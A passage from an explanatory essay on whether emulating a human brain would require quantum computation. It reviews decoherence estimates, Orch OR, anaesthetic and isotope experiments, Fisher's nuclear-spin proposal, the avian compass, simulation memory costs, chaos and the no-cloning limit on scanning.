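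Hagan and colleagues gave a collapse time of half a second for a billion tubulin units, which would involve about a thousand neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part. Twice as many units would collapse in a quarter of a second. For a half-second collapse time, the formula gives an energy of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. The thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature is about twenty trillion times larger, so the cell would have to protect the superposition from much stronger thermal disturbances until gravity could collapse it.

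### Tegmark's calculation

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark worked out how long such protection could last. He compared how long a superposition survives with how long the system takes to change. If the superposition is gone long before the system has changed, ordinary physics describes the system well.

Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in through its membrane. About a million ions cross in a nerve fibre 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with a thousandth of its surface uninsulated, a membrane 8 nanometres thick and a voltage change of a tenth of a volt. In the superposition, each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell. One collision with another ion or a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. If N ions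 each collide Λ times a second, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ) seconds.

The calculated lifetime of the superposition was 10⁻²⁰ seconds for collisions and 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for the electrical pull of nearby ions. A neuron takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Changing the size or insulation of the fibre alters the lifetime by a few powers of ten, which doesn't change the conclusion. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

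For microtubules, Tegmark considered a pulse of electrical polarisation travelling along the tube and carrying about a thousand units of charge. If the pulse is in two places at once, separated by more than the tube's width, the nearest ion outside the tube destroys the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, but the pulse would need about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross even a short microtubule.

### The reply and what followed

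Hagan and colleagues agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but pointed out that Orch OR doesn't require such superpositions. They objected to Tegmark's figure for microtubules, which they thought described a model nobody had proposed. They kept the form of his equation but changed most of its inputs.

| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
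| What is in superposition | The position of a moving pulse | The shapes of tubulin units |
| Distance between the two positions | At least 24 nanometres | About the width of an atomic nucleus, a few millionths of a nanometre |
| Source of the electrical disturbance | A net charge of about 1,000 units | Tubulin's uneven distribution of charge, which has a weaker effect at a distance |
| Effect of the surrounding fluid | None | Weakens the electrical forces tenfold |
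| Lifetime without shielding | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| Lifetime inside a gel | Not considered | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds |

In the equation, the lifetime is inversely proportional to the distance between the two positions. The reply shortens that distance by about seven powers of ten, which accounts for most of the eight or nine that it adds to the lifetime before shielding. The change is hard to defend because atoms in a warm protein jiggle by distances thousands of times greater than the width of a nucleus, so two shapes that differ by so little would have almost indistinguishable effects on the rest of the cell. If the shapes differed by a tenth of a nanometre, enough to matter chemically, the same equation would give a lifetime of a nanosecond or less.

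The figures for the gel are more speculative. Hagan and colleagues suggested that metabolic energy keeps the water around microtubules ordered, much as a constant energy supply keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. If the quantum state lasts at most a tenth of a second, it would have to collapse sooner than in their half-second example, which takes at least five billion tubulin units. A recent review that favours the idea still argues for measuring coherence in microtubules directly (*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*).

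The reply also noted that Tegmark's equation predicts that superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, whereas in real quantum devices they last longer. In 2004, *Quantum Models of Mind* identified a mistake in this objection about the range of temperatures to which it applied. The odd prediction arises because Tegmark cautiously gave each disturbing ion the sharpest position that quantum mechanics allows, and the uncertainty in that position grows as the temperature falls. A brain stays close to 37°C, so the equation's behaviour near absolute zero has little bearing on it.

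Tegmark also argued more broadly that even if the brain contained an undiscovered, long-lived quantum process, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons, so consciousness itself couldn't be quantum. This counts against theories that require the conscious state to stay in superposition while neurons fire. It doesn't rule out a hidden quantum computation that passes its result to neurons only at the end, just as a laboratory quantum computer sends its answer to an ordinary screen.

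Some theorists accept the short lifetimes but still give quantum effects a role in the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp answered Tegmark in 2000 with a paper of the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. In Stapp's theory, the mind acts on the brain through quantum effects that decoherence does not disturb, which he said are not the effects used in quantum computing. In April 2026, the physicist Onur Pusuluk proposed that quantum correlations leave ordinary ones behind as they decay, as Sutter explains in *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information*. Two neurons with the same voltage, temperature and ion concentrations might then take different amounts of time to recover after firing. If Pusuluk is right, brain models need more measurements than anyone now takes, but an ordinary computer could store and update the leftover correlations.

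### An underground test of gravitational collapse

Orch OR also depends on a claim about physics that experimenters can test without studying a brain. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a collapse formula similar to Penrose's. In Diósi's version, random collapses give particles tiny kicks, which make charged particles emit faint radiation.

In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Sandro Donadi, Kristian Piscicchia and colleagues searched for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays. They saw too little of it for the simplest version of the theory to be correct. The theory can fit the data only if the mass of each nucleus is treated as spread over at least 0.05 nanometres, about ten times what the simplest version predicts.

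This also undermines the half-second estimate, which treats mass as concentrated in nuclei a few millionths of a nanometre wide. Spreading the mass out lowers the gravitational self-energy, so the same tubulin would take far longer to collapse. In 2022, a group that included Diósi applied the Gran Sasso results to Orch OR and found the theory highly implausible if it relies on the simplest collapse model. Penrose's own proposal gives a collapse time but no equation for random kicks, so the results do not rule out a version without radiation.

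### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Supporters of Orch OR draw their best biological evidence from anaesthesia, which removes consciousness while sparing other brain functions. The more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs, a pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. This suggests that anaesthetics act in oily pockets inside proteins, and tubulin has such pockets. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a sympathetic account, adds that decades of work on receptors and ion channels have not produced a single complete explanation of anaesthesia.

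Anaesthesia may have no single explanation. *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (Wang and Ozturk, 2026) describes the general belief that each class of anaesthetic probably works through several mechanisms, all of which lead to a similar breakdown in communication between neurons.

*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether microtubules are involved in anaesthetic-induced unconsciousness. The team injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, or the carrier fluid alone. They then gave the rats 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when placed on its back, the standard sign of unconsciousness in rodents.

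Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the experiment, reported in *Conscious active inference II* that the rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug than before it. This was a large effect, at 1.9 standard deviations. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, another team has broadly replicated the finding with other drugs that act on microtubules.

The result is good evidence that microtubules affect how quickly isoflurane works, but nobody measured a quantum state. Microtubules hold a neuron in shape and serve as tracks for moving supplies, so stabilising them could change an animal's response without any quantum effect. *Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a better test, measuring energy transfer in microtubules under several anaesthetics at several doses. If Orch OR is correct, the signals should weaken in proportion to each drug's potency.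 So far, only computer modelling of light emission from tubulin has produced that pattern.

Other experiments have tested how microtubules absorb and emit light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in large microtubule structures could emit light collectively, a quantum effect known as superradiance.

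*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* reports a simpler measurement, the share of absorbed light that was re-emitted. It was 12.4% for free tryptophan, 6.8% for single tubulin units and 17.6% for assembled microtubules. The rise on assembly fits the theory, but it could also come partly from changes in each tryptophan's immediate surroundings, because something in the single units was suppressing their light and assembly may reduce that suppression.

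*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes a related experiment in which researchers measured how far absorbed energy travels between tryptophans in microtubules. The distance was 6.6 nanometres, and it fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in the electrical environment around the tryptophans. All three distances are shorter than one tubulin unit, which is 8 nanometres long, and far shorter than a quantum state spanning a billion units. An excited tryptophan also releases its energy within nanoseconds, whereas Orch OR needs states that last for milliseconds or longer. The light experiments therefore support a brief quantum effect in a purified protein, but they don't show a lasting state or a computation.

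### Fisher's nuclear spins

Fisher looked for the part of the brain where quantum states would be easiest to protect. Many atomic nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them behave like tiny magnets, and these spins interact very weakly with their surroundings. Tegmark's calculation was about the positions of charges, so it doesn't apply to nuclear spins.

In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) first asked which nuclei could serve as qubits. A nucleus with spin ½ has two basic states, up and down, and only magnetic fields disturb it. Nuclei with larger spins are also disturbed by electric fields, which are everywhere in cells. Among the common biological elements, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-½ nuclei. Fisher chose phosphorus, which cells carry in phosphate ions. In water, however, a phosphate ion usually picks up a hydrogen nucleus, which destroys the phosphorus nucleus's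 quantum state in about a second.

The proposed remedy is the Posner molecule, a cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates about a nanometre wide. Laboratory studies have found evidence of it in artificial body fluid. Magnetic disturbances from nearby water would turn the phosphorus spins about 1,000 times a second, but the molecule tumbles about 100 billion times a second, so the disturbances nearly average out. Fisher estimated how long the spins' quantum state would last by dividing the tumbling rate by the square of the disturbance rate, which gives 10¹¹ / (10³)² = 10⁵ seconds, or about a day.

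The rest of the mechanism works as follows:

1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, which is two joined phosphates, into separate ions. To do so it must stop the molecule's rotation, and quantum mechanics ties the possible rotations to the two nuclear spins. The reaction favours one joint spin state, so the two phosphates leave entangled.
2. The phosphates join calcium to form Posner molecules. When two entangled phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules become entangled too.
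3. Neurons take in the molecules while recycling the membranes of the packets that hold their chemical transmitters.
4. Two Posner molecules that meet inside a neuron bind only if their spin states match. The bound pair then breaks up easily and releases calcium, which makes the neuron release more transmitter.

If the two molecules of an entangled pair were in different neurons, binding in one neuron would be correlated with binding in the other, and the neurons' firing would be correlated too. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares the binding step to the read-out in the Kane quantum computer, a design that uses an electron to measure the spin of a phosphorus nucleus.

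An earlier analysis, *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017), worked out what Posner molecules could store and compute in principle. To make the problem manageable, it sometimes assumed complete control over atoms and molecules, which a cell doesn't have.

Later calculations have shortened the estimated lifetime. Fisher's estimates reached 21 days, while Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated 37 minutes, according to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019). Even 37 minutes would be ample for thought, but Player and Hore published the figure in *Posner qubits* (2018) as an upper limit and expected the true lifetime to be much shorter.

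A more serious problem is the molecule's shape. *The Biological Qubit* (2022) found that Posner molecules take many asymmetric forms and lose their entanglement in under a second. This asymmetry also threatens the read-out, because Fisher's binding rule assumes a molecule that looks the same after a third of a turn. In the same calculations, smaller clusters called calcium phosphate dimers could stay entangled for hundreds of seconds, but a theory based on dimers would need a new account of how spins affect binding.

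All of these lifetimes are calculated. Nobody has shown entanglement between phosphate clusters in a test tube, let alone in a neuron.

### Experiments with isotopes

Researchers can use isotopes to test indirectly whether nuclear spin affects biology. An element's isotopes have almost identical chemistry but different numbers of neutrons, and often different spins. If swapping one isotope for another changes a biological process, spin may be the reason.

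Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has two stable isotopes. Fisher estimated that a spin state lasts about 10 seconds in dissolved lithium-7 but as long as five minutes in lithium-6. *Evidence for a possible quantum effect on the formation of lithium-doped amorphous calcium phosphate from solution* (2025), by a team including Fisher, reported that lithium-7 produced more calcium phosphate particles than lithium-6 in otherwise identical solutions. Fisher's theory allows for this difference, because lithium inside a Posner molecule could disturb the phosphorus spins. But lithium-7 is also about a sixth heavier than lithium-6, so an ordinary mass effect is harder to rule out than with heavier elements.

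Researchers at the University of Surrey have studied another way lithium's spin might matter, through chemical reactions involving vitamin C. They found that the two isotopes had distinct spin effects in a model of the brain (AZoM's *Lithium Isotopes Display Distinct Quantum Spin Effects in Brain Model* (2026)). Both lithium studies concern quantum effects on reactions and do not establish whether a neuron holds a quantum state for any length of time.

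The most striking isotope result comes from xenon, an unreactive gas that works as an anaesthetic. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different xenon isotope with 0.5% isoflurane. They measured the xenon concentration at which half the mice stopped righting themselves.

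| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed with isoflurane | Calculated concentration for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The figures for xenon alone are extrapolations, since a mouse cannot breathe 105% xenon at normal pressure. If they are accurate, the isotopes with spin are about a third less potent than those without it. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* puts their potency at 0.71 and 0.67 times that of xenon-132. Xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1%, so mass is an unlikely cause. Li and colleagues suggested that xenon's spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its anaesthetic effect.

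More ordinary explanations are possible. Xenon blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps pass signals between neurons, by competing with the molecule glycine for a binding site on it (*Magnetic field effects in biology*). Spin might alter some step in that process.

One candidate is the radical pair mechanism, which is also a leading explanation of how migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. A reaction leaves two electrons on separate molecules with their spins linked. The pair switches between two joint spin states, and each state leads to different chemical products. A nearby nucleus with spin acts as a magnet and changes how fast the pair switches, and therefore the mix of products. Wang and Ozturk objected that radical pairs in animals' magnetic senses usually form when light strikes a protein, and that nobody has found such pairs in the pockets where anaesthetics act.

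Wang and Ozturk preferred an explanation based on handedness. Most biological molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, and such molecules can filter electrons by their spin even at room temperature. Because xenon's nuclear spin interacts with its electrons, handed molecules might let some isotopes through to the receptor more easily than others. This mechanism would not require long-lived entanglement. Wang and Ozturk proposed checking whether xenon isotopes dissolve differently in oil, and whether they block isolated receptors to different degrees.

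They also stressed that every interpretation, including their own, depends on whether the mouse result can be reproduced. Isoflurane further complicates the interpretation, because it and xenon compete for the same site on the receptor, and a little xenon might weaken isoflurane's effect. If the result is reproduced, it will be strong evidence of a quantum effect in a living brain but weak evidence of a lasting quantum state, because a brief effect of spin on a reaction or on binding could produce the same data.

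In 2026, a team led by Travis Craddock of the University of Waterloo reported that weak magnetic fields and different isotopes also changed how tubulin assembles into microtubules, in a pattern consistent with radical pairs (Technology Networks' *Researchers Harness Quantum Biology To Target Neurodegenerative Diseases*). The experiment used purified protein, and the team plans to study human brain cells next.

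This looks like a real quantum effect on tubulin, the protein at the centre of Orch OR, but it doesn't support that theory's main claim. *Radical pairs may play a role in microtubule reorganization*, which modelled the process earlier, has the spins affect assembly by changing only the rate at which tubulin joins the microtubule. The new rate is the old one multiplied by the relative change in how many pairs end in one of the two spin states. A brain model on an ordinary computer could include that correction with almost no extra computation.

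### Whether anything in the brain needs a quantum explanation

Even if lasting quantum states are possible in the brain, they may not be needed to explain any brain function. The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp argued this in *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006). Neurons signal through spikes and chemical release, processes that involve huge numbers of particles in constant contact with their surroundings. Koch and Hepp knew of no brain function that relies on quantum computation, and thought it was up to quantum-mind theorists to find one.

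Abninder Litt, Chris Eliasmith, Paul Thagard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (2006). They argued that quantum effects operate on the wrong timescales for neural signalling, that living tissue is poorly suited to quantum computation, and that no psychological evidence about consciousness or mathematical thought calls for a quantum explanation. Thagard's earlier proposal about proteins implies that a brain model might need very fine detail, but not that it needs quantum computation.

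The argument doesn't rule out quantum computation in the brain. Neuroscientists cannot fully explain memory, reasoning or anaesthesia, and evolution might have produced a quantum shortcut for something that a slower method could also do. But these gaps in explanation give no particular support to quantum theories.

Defenders reply that the real gap is in explaining experience. Like David Pearce, Hagan and colleagues appealed to quantum coherence to explain the unity of the mind. But ordinary signals already let distant neurons coordinate their activity, so experimenters can't yet use the unity of experience to define a task that a non-quantum brain would fail.

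In 2024, Koch, the physicist Hartmut Neven of Google and others published *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, which proposes ways to look for a link between quantum states and experience. Evidence of such a link could change this assessment. The paper's simplest starting point is the xenon experiment, which it treats as suggestive but unconfirmed.

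## What computer and what scan a quantum brain would require

If experiments confirmed a quantum effect in the brain, the hardware needed to simulate it would depend mostly on how many particles share one entangled state. A laptop can simulate two electrons and twenty atomic nuclei, but no ordinary computer could simulate an arbitrary state spanning thousands of qubits in a neuron. A large enough quantum computer could, but it would have to start in the right state, and the laws of physics may prevent a scanner from reading that state from a brain.

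### The compass in a bird's eye

The magnetic compass of migrating birds is the best-known case of a quantum state that seems to guide an animal's behaviour. In the 2023 post *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics*, Jeffrey Heninger used the compass to argue that emulation needs finer detail than many people expect. Heninger wrote the post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

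The proposed mechanism is a radical pair reaction, the same kind that might explain the xenon results, in a retinal protein called cryptochrome. Blue or green light starts the reaction by moving an electron from one molecule to another. This leaves two linked electrons, which begin in the singlet state, with opposed spins, and can switch to a triplet state, with parallel spins. The Earth's magnetic field changes the rate of switching, depending on which way the bird faces. Singlet pairs turn back into the original pigment, while triplet pairs form a different product. Neurons in the retina detect the balance between pigment and product, so the bird may in effect see the field.

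Heninger cited two successful predictions of this theory: that birds' eyes would contain cryptochromes, and that weak magnetic fields oscillating at radio frequencies would disrupt birds' navigation. *Correlated memory effect of environment in radical-pair magnetoreception* (2026) still calls the radical pair a leading explanation, but biologists have not settled the matter. *Quantum evolution* (2024) mentions a rival model with three radicals. Researchers in Munich report in LMU's *An electric discovery* that pigeons have a separate compass in the inner ear that works by ordinary electromagnetic induction. Scientific American has covered a claim that the liver is involved.

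If the radical-pair theory is right, an ordinary computer can do the necessary calculation. Two electrons have four joint spin states, one singlet and three triplets. Each nucleus with spin ½ doubles the number of states, and each nitrogen nucleus triples it. A minimal model with one spin-½ nucleus beside each electron therefore has 16 states. The most realistic model in *Orientation of birds in radiofrequency fields* has seven nuclei beside each electron, so it has at least 65,536 states.

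*An efficient quantum mechanical method for radical pair recombination reactions* (2016) demonstrated accurate simulations with at least 20 nuclei, a typical number for many problems in chemistry and biology. Smith, Deviers and Kattnig (2022) used up to 21 in *Observations about utilitarian coherence in the avian compass*. If all 21 have spin ½, the model has about 8.4 million states. Storing one 16-byte amplitude for each state takes 134 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

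The computation needed to simulate a radical pair grows exponentially with the number of nuclei, which is why *Simulating spin biology using a digital quantum computer* (2024) tested a quantum algorithm for the task. But a bird emulator wouldn't have to repeat the calculation for every protein in the eye. A programmer could calculate the balance of reaction products once for each strength and direction of the magnetic field and store the results in a table. Heninger acknowledged that the quantum system was simple, that most of the bird could be modelled more coarsely, and that whatever happened after the reaction probably needed no quantum mechanics.

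### Whether harder cases remain undiscovered

Heninger's main argument was that if a bird's compass needs a quantum description, other parts of the bird are more likely to need one too. Biologists also struggle to get good evidence for even simple models of living things, so they would almost certainly have missed any more complicated quantum effects. In a later comment on AI Impacts, Heninger described the compass as mostly evidence that the simplest quantum effects are the easiest to discover.

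The compass also shows that a quantum state can survive in warm tissue for longer than physicists might expect. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, cites an estimate of at least 100 microseconds, about a tenth of a spike's duration.

The main reply had already come up in a LessWrong discussion. In *Might whole brain emulation require quantum-level emulation?*, lukeprog (2011) suggested that quantum effects in photosynthesis and bird navigation made the idea less eccentric than it seemed. The commenter Manfred answered that ion pumps and chlorophyll depend on quantum mechanics anyway, and that the important question is whether a modeller can treat each one separately, using its measured properties.

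Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that he had never seen a coherent description of a case where this would fail. Keeping large or widely separated objects in superposition would seem to take very careful engineering. Another commenter, Davorak, thought the brain was unlikely to run a quantum algorithm that ordinary computers couldn't keep up with. But Davorak thought it likely that other organisms make more use of quantum mechanics than birds and plants do, since such use had already evolved at least twice.

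The compass makes other small quantum effects more likely but is little evidence for large ones, even though Heninger is right that a search will tend to find simple effects first. A radical pair needs one pair of electrons to stay linked for a fraction of a millisecond. For an effect to be too hard for an ordinary computer to simulate, many more particles would have to become entangled, all stay shielded from their surroundings, and influence a neuron in a way that no table of measured rates could capture.

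### Quantum computers inside separate cells

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that if the microtubules in each cell formed a quantum computer, an emulation would need 10¹¹ linked quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. If the cells were not entangled with each other, these computers could exchange ordinary messages, much as neurons exchange spikes. Today's machines have at most a tiny fraction of that many reliable qubits.

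Ordinary computers could handle the simulation if each cell's quantum system were small. The table shows the memory needed to store every amplitude, at 16 bytes each, for a brain of 86 billion neurons.

| Entangled qubits in each neuron | Memory for one neuron | Memory for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 kilobytes | 1,400 terabytes |
| 20 | 17 megabytes | 1.4 million terabytes |
| 30 | 17 gigabytes | 1.5 billion terabytes |
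| 50 | 18 petabytes | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ terabytes |

Storing the state of ten qubits per neuron would take about as much memory as a human-scale spiking model. Thirty qubits per neuron would take more than the roadmap's estimate for tracking the location of every protein complex. If each quantum state disappeared after producing a result, an emulator could save memory by simulating the neurons in turn and reusing the space. That would help with 30 qubits per neuron but not with 130,000, because the number of amplitudes for a single neuron would then have more than 39,000 digits.

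The figure of 130,000 comes from a count of 10¹⁶ microtubules in the brain, with one qubit in each, but the count doesn't follow from its stated inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons filling one thirtieth of the brain's volume. For a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, these inputs give about 4 × 10¹¹ microtubules, or four or five per neuron. With one qubit per microtubule, simulating a neuron would require at most 32 amplitudes, and an ordinary computer could easily simulate all the neurons separately.

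However, one qubit per microtubule is far too few for Orch OR, Penrose and Hameroff's theory, in which each tubulin unit can act as a qubit. A microtubule 769 micrometres long has about 1.2 million units, so five of them would contain more than five million qubits. The roadmap's numbers are best read as an illustration, because the hardware requirement depends almost entirely on what acts as a qubit in a given theory and how many of those qubits are entangled.

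### One entangled state across the brain

If all 10¹⁶ microtubules shared one state, an emulator would need a single quantum computer with 10¹⁶ qubits. An ordinary computer would have to store 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ amplitudes, which Sandberg and Bostrom called physically intractable.

Ordinary memory runs out long before that. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes a simulation on JUPITER, the machine at Jülich, that can run any quantum program on 50 qubits. Each amplitude is a complex number made of two ordinary numbers of 8 bytes each, so the full list takes

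2 × 8 × 2⁵⁰ bytes ≈ 18 petabytes

The list of amplitudes would fill the memory of about 131,000 processors at 128 gigabytes each. JUPITER has only 24,000, so the team reached 50 qubits by storing the amplitudes more compactly. The full list for 100 qubits would need 2 × 10¹⁹ terabytes. Correcting the roadmap's count of microtubules makes no practical difference, because 4 × 10¹¹ entangled qubits are just as far out of reach.

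These figures are for arbitrary quantum states, and many states have shorter descriptions. In Matthew Fisher's theory, for example, each Posner molecule holds six phosphorus spins, so two entangled molecules have twelve spins and take only 4,096 amplitudes to describe. A brain with a billion separate pairs would need a billion of these small calculations, even if the molecules in each pair were in different neurons. The calculation would become intractable only if entanglement spread between pairs until it joined large numbers of molecules in a complicated state.

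In the same comment on AI Impacts, Heninger explained that the positions of particles are harder to handle than their spins because each particle adds three dimensions to the equation. If a computer divides each dimension into 100 steps, one particle requires 10⁶ grid points, two require 10¹² and three require 10¹⁸. The best solvers Heninger knew of handled six dimensions, or two particles. Physicists usually simplify larger systems, for instance by treating all the free electrons in a metal as equivalent, but Heninger thought it was unclear when such shortcuts work. He described the brain as far simpler than an arbitrary system of 10²⁵ atoms, but probably harder than a two-particle problem.

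Sandberg and Bostrom had a more general objection to theories that put so much computing power inside cells. Neurons use a lot of energy, so if the microtubules in one cell formed a powerful quantum computer, it would be puzzling that evolution built a brain with billions of cells. They applied the same objection to a theory of non-quantum computing in microtubules, which put the brain's capacity at 10²⁸ FLOP/s. A defender could answer that a large brain is still needed to connect the senses and muscles, so the objection makes these theories less plausible but doesn't refute them.

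In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) pointed out a similar difficulty. The tasks quantum computers are usually said to do well, such as factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems, have little in common with what people are good at, or with anything that would have helped their ancestors survive.

### Continuous values, noise and chaos

Some people doubt that a digital computer could emulate a brain for reasons other than entanglement. One is that the brain's voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, while a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. In principle, a machine that used infinitely precise values could compute things no Turing machine can.

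A brain is unlikely to use such precision because its parts are noisy. With 16 bits, a computer can divide a range of 100 millivolts, about the size of a spike, into 65,536 steps of 1.5 microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that recordings from brain tissue have background noise of tens of microvolts, so the rounding error would be smaller than the noise. Each extra bit would halve the error. They also suggested ignoring energy differences smaller than the thermal energy of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, except in parts of the brain that are well isolated or change too quickly for heat to disturb them.

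Randomness is no harder to include. Some processes in a synapse involve so few molecules that chance can decide whether a chain of reactions starts. A program can imitate this with a random-number generator whose sequence takes long enough to repeat. If true quantum randomness is required, a small device attached to an ordinary computer can supply it. Either source would fail only if the brain's apparent noise contained hidden patterns that affected behaviour.

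Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system. Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an atom-sized error has grown about 240 million times and is as large as the disk.

AI Impacts collects evidence of similar behaviour in nervous systems. In one group of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During an epileptic seizure in humans, it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so an error grows about a thousandfold in four seconds. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal human brain activity show chaos or noise.

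A quantum computer wouldn't remove this limit, because the difficulty is in measuring the starting state accurately enough. Each doubling of the error uses up one more bit of the measurement's precision. Ordinary computers can already run chaotic models, including the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, but they can't predict the exact path that one real brain will take.

An emulation has to behave in a way the person might have, but it doesn't have to follow the exact path the original takes. If a person hesitates between tea and coffee, the emulation may choose tea when the original chooses coffee. It would be a bad emulation if it chose coffee far more often than the person would, forgot how to make it or stopped recognising the cup.

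### Heninger's case against ordinary computers

Heninger disagreed, writing in AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* that whole brain emulation seems impossible on an ordinary computer. Engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 despite the random motion of its electrons, which gives a computer a stable level between its microscopic parts and its overall behaviour. Heninger saw no such level in the brain, where he thought chaos might occur at any scale, so a molecular disturbance could grow until it changed what a person did. He did not think a complicated deterministic model with a simple random-number generator could reproduce such a system.

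AI Impacts suggests that simple randomness might not be enough, because a chaotic brain can jump between patterns of activity that differ in their averages as well as their details. A programmer who added the same kind of noise to every pattern would get the wrong range of behaviour.

But an emulator can add the randomness at the level of ion channels or synapses and let the model's equations amplify it. If the equations are right, the model should jump between the same patterns as the brain, about as often. Experimenters could test this by running the model many times and comparing the spread of its results with the spread in repeated recordings from real tissue. A mismatch that persisted after they had measured all the relevant chemistry would support Heninger. He also pointed out that no one has a working roundworm emulation, but that is weak evidence because so many of the worm's properties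 are still unmeasured.

Heninger was sympathetic to quantum theories of the mind, though he thought no existing one was satisfying or had solid evidence. Without such a theory, his argument gives no reason to expect a quantum computer to succeed where an ordinary one fails. Sandberg and Bostrom informally rated quantum computation, analog computation and true randomness as very unlikely to be needed for emulation.

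### Why a quantum state is hard to scan

Someone with a large enough quantum computer would still have to load a particular brain's state into it. A scanner can read an ordinary bit without changing it, but measuring a qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information in its amplitudes.

Copying the qubit first and measuring the copies won't work either, because of a result called the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine turns a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s. Quantum operations are linear, so what the machine does to 0 and to 1 determines what it does to any superposition of them. From a qubit with amplitude α for 0 and β for 1, the machine must produce

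α (both 0) + β (both 1)

Two independent copies of the qubit would instead be

α² (both 0) + αβ (first 0, second 1) + αβ (first 1, second 0) + β² (both 1)

These match only if α or β is zero. The machine can therefore copy a definite 0 or 1, but it turns a superposition into an entangled pair. As Aaronson notes, the theorem applies only to unknown states. Anyone who knows how a state was made can repeat the procedure to make more copies, but nobody has such a procedure for a living brain.

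Quantum teleportation can still move an unknown state from one place to another. The sender measures the original qubit together with half of an entangled pair, then transmits the result as ordinary data. The receiver uses that data to recreate the state in the other half of the pair. The measurement destroys the original state, so teleportation would leave no second copy for a backup. Each qubit uses up one entangled pair, so teleporting the state of 10¹⁶ qubits would take 10¹⁶ pairs, as well as precise access to every qubit in the brain.

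The scanning methods in the roadmap would lose the quantum state altogether, because most involve freezing or chemically fixing a brain and cutting it into thin slices. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that the main obstacle to quantum-level emulation may be fundamental limits on scanning, rather than computing power or scientific understanding.

This obstacle matters only if the brain's quantum state stores something an emulation has to preserve. If the state forms and disappears many times a second, an emulator could start with a typical one, just as it could start with typical random noise. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point about electrical activity. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped for a time, so their memories and personalities must have survived in some other form.

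Those recoveries don't rule out memories stored in nuclear spins, which could outlast electrical activity. But people remember events from decades ago, and even Fisher's most optimistic estimate for nuclear spins was 21 days. A quantum memory that lasted for decades would need continual error correction, which no one has found in the brain. Long-term memories more likely depend on structures such as synapses, which a scanner could measure without breaking any law of physics.

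### Aaronson's question about copying

Aaronson thinks the brain is almost certainly not a quantum computer, but he thinks quantum mechanics might still prevent a machine from copying everything in the brain that affects behaviour. A single photon might alter the motion of a few molecules near a sodium channel, causing the channel to open and a neuron to fire. If chaos amplified such events, a person's choices could depend on quantum states that no scanner could read.

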